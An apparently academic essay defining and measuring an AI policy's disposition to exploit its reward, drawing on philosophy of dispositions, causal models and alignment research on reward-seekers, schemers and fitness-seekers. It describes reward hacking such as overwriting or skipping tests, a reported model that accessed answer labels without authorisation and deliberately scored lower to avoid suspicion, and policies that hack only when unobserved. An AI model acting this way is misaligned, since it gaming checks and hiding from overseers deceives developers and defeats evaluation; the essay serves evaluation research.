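x is disposed to give response r under condition C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, x would give r.

A C-case is a scenario in which the stimulus condition holds and everything causally relevant to the response is specified. If the stimulus is a writable test file, a C-case would specify the exact prompt, the bug, the tools and any filter on the model's commands. One thing is more disposed to respond than another if it would respond in a greater proportion of its C-cases. For example, the crystal glass would break in nearly all of the cases in which someone drops it, while the block would break in very few. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this account needs no special clause for finks and masks, because a fragile glass would still break in a suitable proportion of cases even if it would survive when something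 protects it.

Manley and Wasserman first considered requiring the response in most cases, but that is too strict, because an illness can be disposed to spread on contact even if most contacts don't pass it on. Requiring the response in a "suitable" proportion of cases avoids this problem but is vague, and Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. She suggests that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in a great many of them it sits safely in a cupboard.

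Van Rooij and Schulz add that the proposal is hard to test if context sets the proportion and nobody explains how. They start instead from the idea that things of one kind are disposed to respond if they are significantly more likely to do so than things of alternative kinds. Comparing policies this way would suit a developer choosing a model. But if every available model hacked in 90% of cases, none would count as disposed to hack. An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the proportion itself.

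### From a proportion to an expected probability

Chance causes a problem for counting the cases in which a thing *would* respond. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking whenever someone drops it. If even a 1% chance of survival makes "it would break" false, then the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, although the object is very fragile.

Counting the cases in which it would *probably* break gives the right answer for this object but discards a lot of information about how likely breaking is in each case. If a policy hacks with probability 0.10 in every case, the count is zero, even though the policy hacks on about one run in ten. Manley and Wasserman recognise this problem and say that a case in which a thing would very probably break should count for more than one in which its chance of breaking is only moderately high.

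It is natural to extend their proposal by weighting each case by the probability of the response. Let h_π(c) be the probability that policy π hacks in case c. Let μ be a distribution over cases, which gives each case a weight μ(c), with all the weights adding up to 1. The policy's degree of disposition to hack, relative to μ, is its expected probability of hacking:

H_μ(π) = E_μ[h_π(c)] = Σ μ(c) h_π(c).

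Vetter prefers to specify each case as an entire possible course of events, including how any chance process turns out. The object then either breaks or doesn't in each case, so we can go back to counting cases. She finds it odd to define a disposition by the chance of the response rather than the response itself, since this seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking. For a policy, the two methods can give the same number. If each case includes the random draw that selects the model's output, and we weight the draws by their probabilities, the share of cases that contain a hack is H_μ(π).

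The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for Manley and Wasserman. There are infinitely many cases, some of which presumably matter more than others, and it is unclear how to compare the sizes of two infinite sets. The distribution μ solves the mathematical part of this problem by assigning weights to the cases, but someone still has to choose μ. If the cases form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

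### Two policies that change places

The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose we compare two new policies. The uniform policy hacks with probability 0.10 in every case, while the concentrated policy always hacks when it can read the grader's code and never hacks otherwise. If the code is readable in 1% of cases, the concentrated policy scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, a tenth of the uniform policy's score. If the developer then moves both policies to a product where the code is readable in 30% of cases, the concentrated policy scores 0.30, three times the uniform policy's score, which is still 0.10.

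| Share of cases with readable grader code | Uniform policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The concentrated policy now hacks three times as often as the uniform one, although neither policy has changed. Which of them is more disposed to hack depends on the distribution we specify.

The distribution depends partly on how the stimulus condition is defined. If the claim is that a policy is disposed to hack when it can read the grader's code, only cases with readable code count, and the concentrated policy scores 1. If the claim covers loopholes in general, the same policy resembles the concrete block, which is sturdy except for one weak spot. An evaluator can narrow the stimulus condition only after finding what triggers the hacking. Readable code is an obvious thing to check, but the trigger could be an odd combination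 of wording, tools and file names that nobody would think to try.

Weak spots like this are easy to miss. If an evaluator draws 100 cases at random from the original distribution and runs each one once, the concentrated policy has a 37% chance of never hacking (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while the uniform policy has about a 0.003% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, the evaluator needs 29 cases for the uniform policy and 299 for the concentrated one.

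Rerunning the same cases does not help with the concentrated policy. An evaluator who runs ten cases 100 times each gets 1,000 results, but has only about a 10% chance of including a case with readable code. With 1,000 different cases, the evaluator would almost certainly include one. Repeated runs still help measure how much the policy's behavior varies between runs of the same case.

### Who chooses the distribution

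The people who assemble a benchmark often choose the distribution unintentionally, because the score weights every task equally. For a deployed model, a record of real use is a better guide, but it can become outdated when customers bring harder tasks or the developer adds tools. The older environments in which Anthropic's classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 were unrepresentative in this way.

Users can also shift the distribution deliberately. Someone who discovers that the concentrated policy games any grader it can read might make the grader's code readable every time. An agent can change its own circumstances too, for example by searching the disk until it finds the grader's code. If cases were defined partly by whether that code is in view, their distribution would depend on the policy being tested. It is better to have each case describe only the start of an episode and to count whatever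 the policy does after that.

An average works well when each hack does a little harm and the harms add up, as when a coding model special-cases a test and someone later has to fix the program. If some hacks do much more harm than others, each one should count in proportion to its cost. Suppose a hack costs 1,000 units when the grader's code is readable, because those jobs happen to control payments, and 1 unit otherwise. Under the original distribution, the expected cost per case is

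- uniform policy: 0.10 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 1.1;
- concentrated policy: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

The concentrated policy hacks a tenth as often but costs about nine times as much.

The worst case matters more than the average when an adversary can pick the case, or when a single hack could do irreversible damage. The measure is then the highest value of h_π(c), which is 0.10 for the uniform policy and 1 for the concentrated one. But a maximum over every possible input is useless for comparing models, because the inputs include prompts that order the model to overwrite its tests, and most capable models would probably score close to 1. A worst-case measure therefore also depends on which cases the evaluator chooses to admit, and the evaluator has to state them.

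Another option is to take the worst average over a range of plausible distributions. If the share of cases with readable code could be anything from 1% to 30%, the worst average is 0.10 for the uniform policy and 0.30 for the concentrated one. This figure is sensible for a developer who doesn't know how customers will use a model but can put limits on it.

### Placing propensities on a scale

A pupil's percentage on an exam depends on how hard the questions are, much as a hack rate depends on the choice of cases. Item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, deals with this by estimating the pupil's ability separately from each question's difficulty. In a standard version, the probability of a correct answer is

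P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability rises as θ passes b. The ability is a latent variable, meaning that statisticians infer it from the answers rather than observe it directly.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend this model to propensities, by which they mean systematic tendencies in behaviour. More ability never hurts in the standard model, but one can have too much or too little of a propensity such as caution. They therefore give each question a band from b_l to b_u, and success is likely when the model's propensity θ falls inside it. Their bi-logistic model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

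P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

Here r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curves steeper for narrow bands. The probability is exactly 1 in the middle of the band, because of the denominator, and usually close to 0.5 at either edge.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. On their scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1, so it allows a good deal of recklessness but only a little excess caution. With a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 1 at θ = −1, about 0.54 at θ = 1 and about 0.17 at θ = 2.

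Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that mistakes should reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands using written rubrics. The researchers then ran twelve language models without a system prompt and with each of seven that ranged from strongly biased in one direction to strongly biased in the other. Each time, they estimated θ as the value that made the observed answers most probable.

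For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Some correlations were lower, such as 0.60 for GPT-4o on introversion. This is good evidence that the method can detect a bias the prompt openly requests, but weaker evidence that it would detect a tendency a model shows only when it thinks nobody is checking.

They also tested whether propensities help predict performance on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure them. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions it would answer correctly, first from 18 ratings of the abilities a question demands, then from those ratings plus ratings of the propensities it demands. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. When they trained on five benchmarks and predicted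 the sixth, the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

The gain of 0.019 is small, but it appeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. The added inputs described the questions, not the models' estimated values of θ, so the result is only indirect evidence that a θ measured on one set of questions predicts what a model will do on another.

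None of the four propensities is reward hacking, though one could imagine a scale for it. A policy at one end would refuse to edit a test file even when the user legitimately asked for new tests, and a policy at the other end would rewrite the tests whenever it could. If a single θ described a policy well, an evaluator could estimate it once and then predict the hack rate for any distribution of cases with known bands.

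In the bi-logistic model, a policy that passes questions with narrow bands should also pass questions with wider bands around them. But the concentrated policy could pass very demanding questions and fail an easy one because the grader's code was visible. If such questions were rare, the fitted θ would describe a well-behaved policy and leave the failures as unexplained noise.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released a much larger set of materials in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with 8,376 questions on 28 propensities. These include risk aversion, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, but not reward hacking. GPT-4o wrote each question to separate two neighbouring levels on a scale from −3 to 3, and a label recorded the intended band. GPT-5.1 then judged the band from the question and the rubric, without seeing the label. The judged band matched the intended one exactly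 for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

That agreement is reasonable for coarse measurements, but many of the bands are too uncertain to support fine distinctions between models. Both language models used the same rubrics, so their agreement shows consistency, not that the bands are correct. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. They also recommend studying propensities in agents that act over many steps. This seems essential for reward hacking, because a model that picks the honest option in a multiple-choice question might still overwrite a test file when it has access to one.

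## Capability, habit and reward-seeking

Two coding models can hack successfully at the same rate even if one tries at almost every opportunity and usually fails, while the other seldom tries but nearly always succeeds. Even among policies that attempt hacks equally often and with equal success, some may hack out of habit and others because they expect it to earn reward. Anyone who claims that a policy is disposed to exploit its reward has to say which of these differences matter.

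### Capability

Philosophers have long analysed abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. For a trained model the success has to be reliable, since a single one might be luck. Performance also depends a good deal on the prompt, the tools and the way the software samples outputs. So the analysis becomes:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of tasks whenever it tries.

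A model tries to do X, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which doesn't require the model to have a will. An evaluator can check this by altering the input. The output should change when the alteration is relevant to doing X and stay the same when it isn't. For example, if a model is trying to overwrite a test file, moving the file to another folder should change the path in its command, but rewording the bug report should not. A model that always prints the same command, even when no such file exists, is only repeating a string. The check isn't conclusive, because different processes inside a network can produce the same pattern of outputs.

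A model also has to notice a loophole before it can try to use it. Leaving aside hacks that happen by accident, we can therefore split the hack rate into three factors:

P(hack) = P(notices) × P(tries, given that it notices) × P(succeeds, given that it tries).

Suppose one model notices the loophole in 50% of runs, tries to use it in 4% of those, and succeeds in half of its attempts. A second model notices it in 2% of runs, always tries to use it, and also succeeds in half of its attempts. Both have a hack rate of 1%. Now suppose that a more capable successor to each model notices the loophole in 90% of runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, but is no more or less likely to try once it has noticed. The first successor hacks in about 3% of runs and the second in 81%.

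A low hack rate may therefore show only that the model can't find or carry out the hack, as with the older models that Anthropic used for checking its training environments. To investigate, an evaluator can point out the loophole and ask the model to use it. If the model tries and fails, its low hack rate is poor evidence of restraint. If it succeeds, it can carry out the hack, though it might never have found the loophole unaided.

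A model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it is able to do it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems mostly to reduce how often it tries, and a different prompt can often get it to try again. If no prompt could, it would be unclear whether the model still had the ability. The conditional analysis has a known difficulty with such cases, because someone who would succeed if they tried may be unable to try.

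A policy is able to do something if it would do it under even one favourable set of conditions, but whether it is disposed to do it depends on how it behaves across a range of cases. Policy A repairs bugs honestly unless a user tells it to overwrite the tests. It is therefore able to overwrite them, but it isn't disposed to do so when it merely finds them writable.

Skill at the intended task can also hide a disposition to hack. A policy that special-cases the tests whenever it would otherwise fail will hack on half of its problems if it can solve the other half. If further training lets it solve 95%, its hack rate falls to 5%, although it still special-cases the tests on every problem it can't solve. Its hack rate would rise again on harder problems.

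### Habit

A policy can also hack without understanding what a reward is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds `pytest.mark.skip` to difficult tests. This marker makes pytest, a tool that runs tests for Python programs, skip a test so that it can't fail. If skipping tests led to reward in training, the algorithm would have made skipping more likely on similar inputs, even if nothing in the network represented a grader or a score. The policy that steered the boat around the lagoon in CoastRunners presumably didn't understand what a reward is either.

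Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by making an action's outcome less desirable and seeing whether the action continues, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the classic experiments. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it wants food less. In the test, pressing the lever delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. Rats tended to press less after moderate training, as they would if they had been pressing to get the food, but they tended to keep pressing after extensive training.

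*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the outcome-devaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. For a language model with fixed weights, the unannounced method works only if the model can detect the change. If a developer silently stops rewarding skipped tests, even a policy that acts only to maximize its score will keep skipping them.

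In experiments where Wang and colleagues leaked answers to models, their hacking model went on copying when the leaked answer was wrong. This may be a habit, since copying a wrong answer earns no reward, or the model may have mistaken the wrong answer for the right one. A better test of habit would be to tell the model that the leaked answer is wrong and see whether it still copies it.

### Reward-seeking

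Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treat a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. They measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

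A model is reward-seeking in this sense with respect to a particular kind of input. The same model might choose its responses by what seems to please the user in ordinary conversation and by what it thinks the grader checks in coding tasks. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that value it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification by their developers.

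The model that skips hard tests hacks without seeking reward. Another policy might seek reward but not hack, because it believes an engineer reads every program and rejects any that tamper with the tests. It repairs the bug because it expects an honest repair to score best. If it came to believe that only the test results counted, it might start overwriting the tests.

Some reward-seekers might not hack even when they believe that hacking would be rewarded. For example, a model could write code in whatever style it thinks the grader will score highest but not tamper with the tests, because its other inclinations are stronger. Reasoning about the grader also doesn't by itself make a model a reward-seeker, since the model might reason at length about what the grader will reward and then do what the user asked.

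Still, Højmark and colleagues expect models with sophisticated and varied hacks to be more likely to seek reward generally. They cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A rote habit is unlikely to explain this, because the model adjusted its hack to how someone might react. It is less clear that the model was seeking reward, since it may mainly have been avoiding detection.

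### Does hacking show that policies pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a policy but doesn't generally become its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as a rule for grabbing trash that comes into view. Even if the robot eventually learns what the button does, Turner thinks it would have no reason to seize the button, because its training strengthened computations about trash rather than reward. A policy would most directly become focused on reward if thoughts about reward already guided its choices, since training would then strengthen those thoughts.

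Training selects for policies that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in the room, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He would therefore usually expect training to select for reward-seeking over time. Loopholes strengthen his objection because they let a policy earn reward without completing the task. When the test file is writable, a policy that only tries to repair the bug gets nothing for the bugs it can't repair, while a policy that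 pursues reward gets full reward for them. But a policy with a habit of overwriting test files gets full reward for them too. The loophole therefore favours both policies over the honest one, but doesn't favour pursuing reward over the habit.

Turner made a related point in 2025, when people were citing recent cases of reward hacking against his essay. He replied that "reward hacking" had come to mean both increasing the reward signal for its own sake and finding unintended solutions that happen to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. He said nearly all the documented cases were of the second kind, which his essay had not been about. He also doubted that much can be concluded when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", because the model could be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what people have written about AI.

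He now partly agrees with his critics. He thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward, because language models already have the concept before that training begins. He also accepts that a policy could choose ordinary hacks because they score well, without ever tampering with the reward signal, and said that nobody knew how to test reliably for this. Højmark and colleagues' method is an attempt at such a test.

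The two sides don't always mean the same thing by "pursuing reward". Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward. A policy with enough habits could meet it and still not seek reward as Højmark and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the policy to represent the grader.

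### Fitness-seekers

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, makes the most developed case for expecting reward-seekers, and it shares much of Turner's view. Like Turner, it treats a policy as a mixture of computations that training strengthens or weakens. It predicts that a computation will gain influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motivation could meet this standard equally well. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to whether training preserves it. A schemer wants to survive training only because this serves a long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives, such as hardcoding test answers and flattering users, that together earn just as much reward.

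As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes, these motivations lead to the same behaviour in training, so we can't tell from a training record which of them a policy has. Mallen and Shlegeris look instead at what happens when training moves on to new tasks. If a model with a habit of skipping hard Python tests starts training on spreadsheets with an automatic checker, the habit is useless, but an inclination to work out what the checker accepts is useful immediately. Each new kind of task can strengthen that inclination again. *Physics of RL* formalises this advantage, which depends on what the model learns in one environment carrying over to others.

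The argument is stronger when training is more varied. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow drive for each may be enough to earn nearly all the reward. Habits are also quicker to compute than reasoning about a grader, and a policy may never come across the hacks that would distinguish a reward-seeker from an honest policy. So the argument makes reward-seeking plausible in models trained on many different tasks, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking causes any particular hack.

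Mallen extends the argument in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which holds that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find similar policies plausible. A policy might pursue reward over a whole episode, or only the return that follows each action. These are equivalent when training gives one reward at the end of the episode. A policy might also pursue influence, meaning it aims to be the policy that developers deploy. Rote patterns such as hardcoding answers don't count as fitness-seeking.

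An influence-seeker might not exploit a loophole that would earn it high reward. Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act, and the model can predict that they would retrain it if it accepted. A pure reward-seeker accepts because it pursues only reward in the current episode, whereas an influence-seeker declines and stays in use. Its refusal would look like honesty, but it might well use the same loophole if it predicted that nobody would notice.

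*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* provides some evidence about versions of o3 from before its safety training. The model had to produce a number, and a stray field in the prompt indicated that it would earn reward for a number that went against the instructions. The model often followed the field when it was labeled "reward", and as training went on, it increasingly did so with labels such as "score" or "grade". It didn't follow the field when the label was "cost" or "loss". The version from late in training sometimes followed the field even after the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user.

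A habit of obeying every stray field wouldn't produce this pattern, but a habit of obeying fields with reward-like labels could. People who discussed the results disagreed about what kind of fitness-seeker the model was. One argued that only something close to a pure reward-seeker would misbehave so openly, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid revealing itself. Another replied that the model often convinced itself that the threat of review was a bluff. It might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that developers would not seriously retrain it over a toy exercise.

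### When a loophole stops paying

The rival accounts make different predictions about a policy that learns that its usual hack no longer works. When a policy overwrites a test file, the overwriting makes the tests pass, and the pass earns reward. A developer can break this chain in either place. They can tell the policy that the grader now runs a fresh copy of the tests, so that overwriting the file no longer produces a pass. Or they can tell it that passes no longer affect its score, because a person will grade the program by reading it. If the policy believes what they say and its weights stay the same, we should expect roughly this:

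| What drives the hack | Overwriting no longer produces a pass | Passing no longer earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of overwriting test files | Continues | Continues |
| The aim of making the tests pass | Stops | Continues |
| The aim of getting reward | Stops | Stops |

Turner's account suggests that most policies will belong in the first two rows, because they will keep doing whatever past reward strengthened. A kludge would do the same. If Mallen is right that training on varied tasks favours reward-seekers, more policies should belong in the last row. An influence-seeker doesn't fit neatly into the table, because its behaviour depends on whether it thinks the hack will affect its chances of deployment.

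The middle row is a borderline case of reward-seeking because a test suite is part of both the task and the grader. The choice of evaluation matters here, since an evaluator who only announced the fresh copy of the tests could mistake a policy disposed to make tests pass for one disposed to seek reward.

A reward-seeker may stop overwriting tests without becoming honest. Højmark and colleagues expect it to redirect its effort to whatever it now thinks determines its reward. If it thinks a human reader's judgment does, it might write a better program, or add confident comments that hide a bad one.

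These differences could disappear if training continued after the loophole stopped earning reward. The habit would probably fade, and a reward-seeker would already have stopped using the loophole, so eventually neither policy would exploit it. They could still differ later, because the reward-seeker might return to the loophole as soon as it believed that overwriting earned reward again, while the other policy might have lost the habit.

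### A broad and a narrow sense

"Disposed to exploit its reward" can mean two things. In the broad sense, a policy is disposed to use loopholes, whatever the cause. In the narrow sense, it is disposed to use them because they increase its reward, and would use them less if it believed they didn't.

Let h₁ be a policy's hack rate over a set of cases when it believes the loophole will increase its reward, and h₀ its rate over the same cases when it believes the loophole won't. The difference h₁ − h₀ roughly measures the narrow disposition. A policy that hacks by habit might have a rate of 0.90 either way, so the difference is 0. A reward-seeker might have h₁ = 0.90 and h₀ = 0.05, so the difference is 0.85. If an evaluator tested both policies only in cases where the policies believed a careful person would catch and reject any hack, the reward-seeker would hack in 5% of runs and look far safer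 than the habitual hacker.

The broad sense is usually enough to estimate the damage a known loophole will do, provided the test cases resemble real use. The narrow sense matters more when a developer is deciding whether closing that loophole will solve the problem. Once it is closed, a policy with a single habit will have nothing left to exploit, even if it keeps making the same edit that no longer works, but a policy that hacks because hacking raises its reward may search for another way to raise it.

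## A definition put together and applied to example policies

An evaluator can investigate what causes a policy to hack by comparing its hack rate when it expects a loophole to be rewarded with its rate when it doesn't. The comparison works only if the evaluator changes nothing except whether the loophole is rewarded. Two recent philosophical accounts analyse dispositions in terms of such changes, and they provide much of what a usable definition needs.

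### Dispositions in causal models

Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly instead of just observing it. Suppose a policy special-cases the tests on 40% of hard problems and never on easy ones, whether or not it can see the grader's code. The logs contain equal numbers of hard and easy problems, but the code is visible in 80% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones. The hack rate in the logs is then 32% when the code is visible and 8% when it isn't. If the evaluator decides at random which problems show the code, the rate is 20% either way. In the usual notation, P(hack | visible) is 0.32, but P(hack | do(visible)) is 0.20.

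In 2019, Alexander Gebharter and Florian Fischer built an analysis of dispositions on interventions. They use causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of the variables' values. As Turyn explains, their central condition is that a kind of thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if there is some context c in which

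P(r | do(s, c)) > P(r | do(c)).

The context is a set of background conditions. A well-packed glass still counts as fragile because dropping it unpacked would raise its chance of breaking, even though dropping it in its packing wouldn't. The definition needs no extra clause for dispositions that involve chance, because the stimulus only has to make the response more likely.

The analysis excludes some mimics, which are objects that behave as if they had a disposition they lack. If someone hits a dropped concrete block with a sledgehammer just as it lands, the drop doesn't cause the block to break, so the block doesn't count as fragile. But if a styrofoam dish is struck near the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears apart any dish he hears struck, the striking does cause the dish to break, so the dish counts as disposed to break when struck. Gebharter and Fischer accept this result. It would be awkward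 for an evaluator. If an engineer edits every writable test that a model's program fails, the engineer acts as the Hater does, and the model would count as disposed to change its tests.

Turyn objects that Gebharter and Fischer exclude partial masks by requiring a mask to cancel the effect of the stimulus. He also objects that they treat finks as a kind of mask, which makes it harder to predict what will happen next time. If a security service patches a policy's weights when the policy opens a test file, and leaves the patch in place, the policy will behave well on the next job even with the service off. But hacking that was blocked only by a filter discarding the policy's edits will succeed as soon as someone removes the filter.

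A policy needs only one suitable context to count as disposed to exploit its reward signal, and almost any capable language model will overwrite a writable test file when ordered to. To be useful to an evaluator, a definition therefore has to specify which contexts count.

Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations that give the value of a variable in terms of its causes. His main example is buoyancy, but the equations carry over to test files. Let W be 1 if the file is writable, B be 1 if the policy has the causal base for overwriting it, and H be 1 if the file ends up overwritten. Each is otherwise 0. Then

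H ⇐ B × W,

where the arrow means that the right side determines the left. For a policy with the base, this reduces to H ⇐ W. That equation implies both that the file would end up overwritten if it were writable and that it wouldn't if it were read-only. Friend needs the second conditional because of cases like an object on a fishing line, which rises when it is in water but would rise out of water too, and so isn't shown to be buoyant.

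Finks, masks and mimics change the equations:

| Interference | Equations |
|---|---|
| None | H ⇐ B × W |
| Mask: a filter, F, blocks the edit | H ⇐ B × W × (1 − F) |
| Fink: a writable file removes the base | B ⇐ 1 − W, H ⇐ B × W |
| Fink: a writable file creates the base | B ⇐ W, H ⇐ B × W |
| Mimic: an engineer, E, edits any writable file | E ⇐ W, H ⇐ (B + E − B × E) × W |

Friend proposes that a thing has the disposition if the true equation reduces to the simple one, H ⇐ W, when some of its variables take particular values. For a masked policy, setting F to 0 is enough. For finks, we have to hold B at the value it had before the file became writable, much as Lewis requires a thing to keep its causal base. Friend's formula doesn't state this restriction, but without it we could set B to 1 for any policy, and every policy would have the disposition.

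The definition needs another condition to rule out the mimic. Setting E to 1 reduces the mimic's equation to H ⇐ W even if B is 0, so the engineer's edits would make an honest policy count as disposed to hack. Friend therefore adds that the simple equation must hold because of the right kind of process. An object that shoots upwards because its underside reacts chemically with the water isn't buoyant, since buoyancy works through the force of the liquid on the object. The process can still vary in its details. Some fragile things break at ionic bonds and others at covalent ones, and a policy can likewise exploit a loophole from habit or by calculation.

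### Building the definition

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a bug-repairing model is disposed to exploit its tests. The developer has to say what the claim is about, because the weights alone can have different dispositions from the weights with a prompt, memory and tools. Here the bearer of the disposition is the weights, θ.

The claim also needs a class of cases and a distribution over them, μ, because changing the mix of cases can reverse which of two policies is more disposed to exploit its reward signal. How the developer chooses the cases can bias the result. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models for acts that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Their first scenarios typically produced no such acts, so they revised the scenarios until some occurred. They point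 out that if researchers revise one scenario until a model misbehaves and then write a comparison version, the comparison will tend to show less misbehaviour even when the difference between the versions has no effect.

This could easily happen with loopholes. Suppose a policy hacks on 20% of runs whatever the wording. The developer tries ten wordings with ten runs each and keeps the one with the most hacks, which will average about four. A comparison version in which exploiting the loophole earns no reward will average two, so the reward will seem to double the hack rate. Running both versions again after choosing the wording, and counting only the new runs, removes this bias. Järviniemi and colleagues also tried their revisions on randomly chosen settings and models, to avoid favouring the comparison they expected to matter.

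Only cases with a loophole that the policy can find and use should count. Otherwise, a policy that can't exploit loopholes would look like one that isn't disposed to, and the score would confuse tendency with capability, a fault that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find in many propensity scores. The developer should also report what share of the original cases remains. If a policy can exploit 10% of the loopholes and does so 60% of the time, its score is 0.60, but it exploits a loophole in only 6% of the original cases. To compare two policies, the developer can use the cases that both can exploit.

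The definition can use Wang and colleagues' criterion for the manifestation, which counts an act as a hack if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole is present but fails once someone removes the loophole. The same act must still count as a hack when the loophole earns no reward, or no policy could hack in those cases. Under Friend's requirement about the process, the act must also be part of the policy's own output and a response to the loophole, which excludes edits by an engineer and programs that pass by luck.

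The definition also requires the policy to keep the weights θ throughout each run. This rules out finks, such as a service that removes the causal base during the test or a training procedure that adds one. If the disposition belonged to a whole agent, the developer would restore the same memory and tools before each run and prevent outside changes to them.

To deal with masks, the developer makes a list, K, of the conditions that might interfere and the setting of each. K might specify that the prompt doesn't forbid editing tests, that no filter checks the model's commands, and that nothing in the input mentions an evaluation. Finally, a threshold, t, turns the score into a yes or no while allowing for policies that hack on only some runs.

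### The formula

Each case c has two versions. The loophole is equally visible in both, and the input says just as plainly whether it pays. Let

p⁺(c) = P(π_θ hacks | do(loophole pays), c, K)

p⁻(c) = P(π_θ hacks | do(loophole doesn't pay), c, K).

The scores for the two senses of the disposition are

Broad = E_μ[p⁺(c)]

Narrow = E_μ[p⁺(c) − p⁻(c)].

Relative to μ, K and t, a policy is disposed to exploit its reward in the broad sense if its broad score is at least t, and in the narrow sense if its narrow score is at least t. Since p⁻ can't be negative, the narrow score is never higher than the broad one, so every policy that is disposed in the narrow sense is also disposed in the broad sense.

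The subtraction reflects an idea about agency from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right on an icy floor and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability drops to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it should start to choose left, whereas a mouse that merely had a habit of going right would keep choosing right.

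Kenton and colleagues say a trained policy generally isn't an agent by this definition, because it no longer adapts once its weights are fixed. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A model that skips hard tests out of habit fits this account. But a language model can read that a loophole won't be rewarded and change its behaviour within the same episode. A high narrow score is evidence that the policy itself adapts, not only the training process.

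*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests another comparison. It holds, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would serve the agent just as well were the outcome guaranteed. For example, a recommender algorithm intends to keep someone watching if, were they certain to keep watching anyway, it would do just as well by showing them something less addictive. The equivalent test for a coding model would promise it full reward whatever it submits. A reward-seeker would then have no reason either to hack or to avoid hacking, so the test might show little. It would have a clear reason to stop hacking if an honest repair were rewarded and the hack were not.

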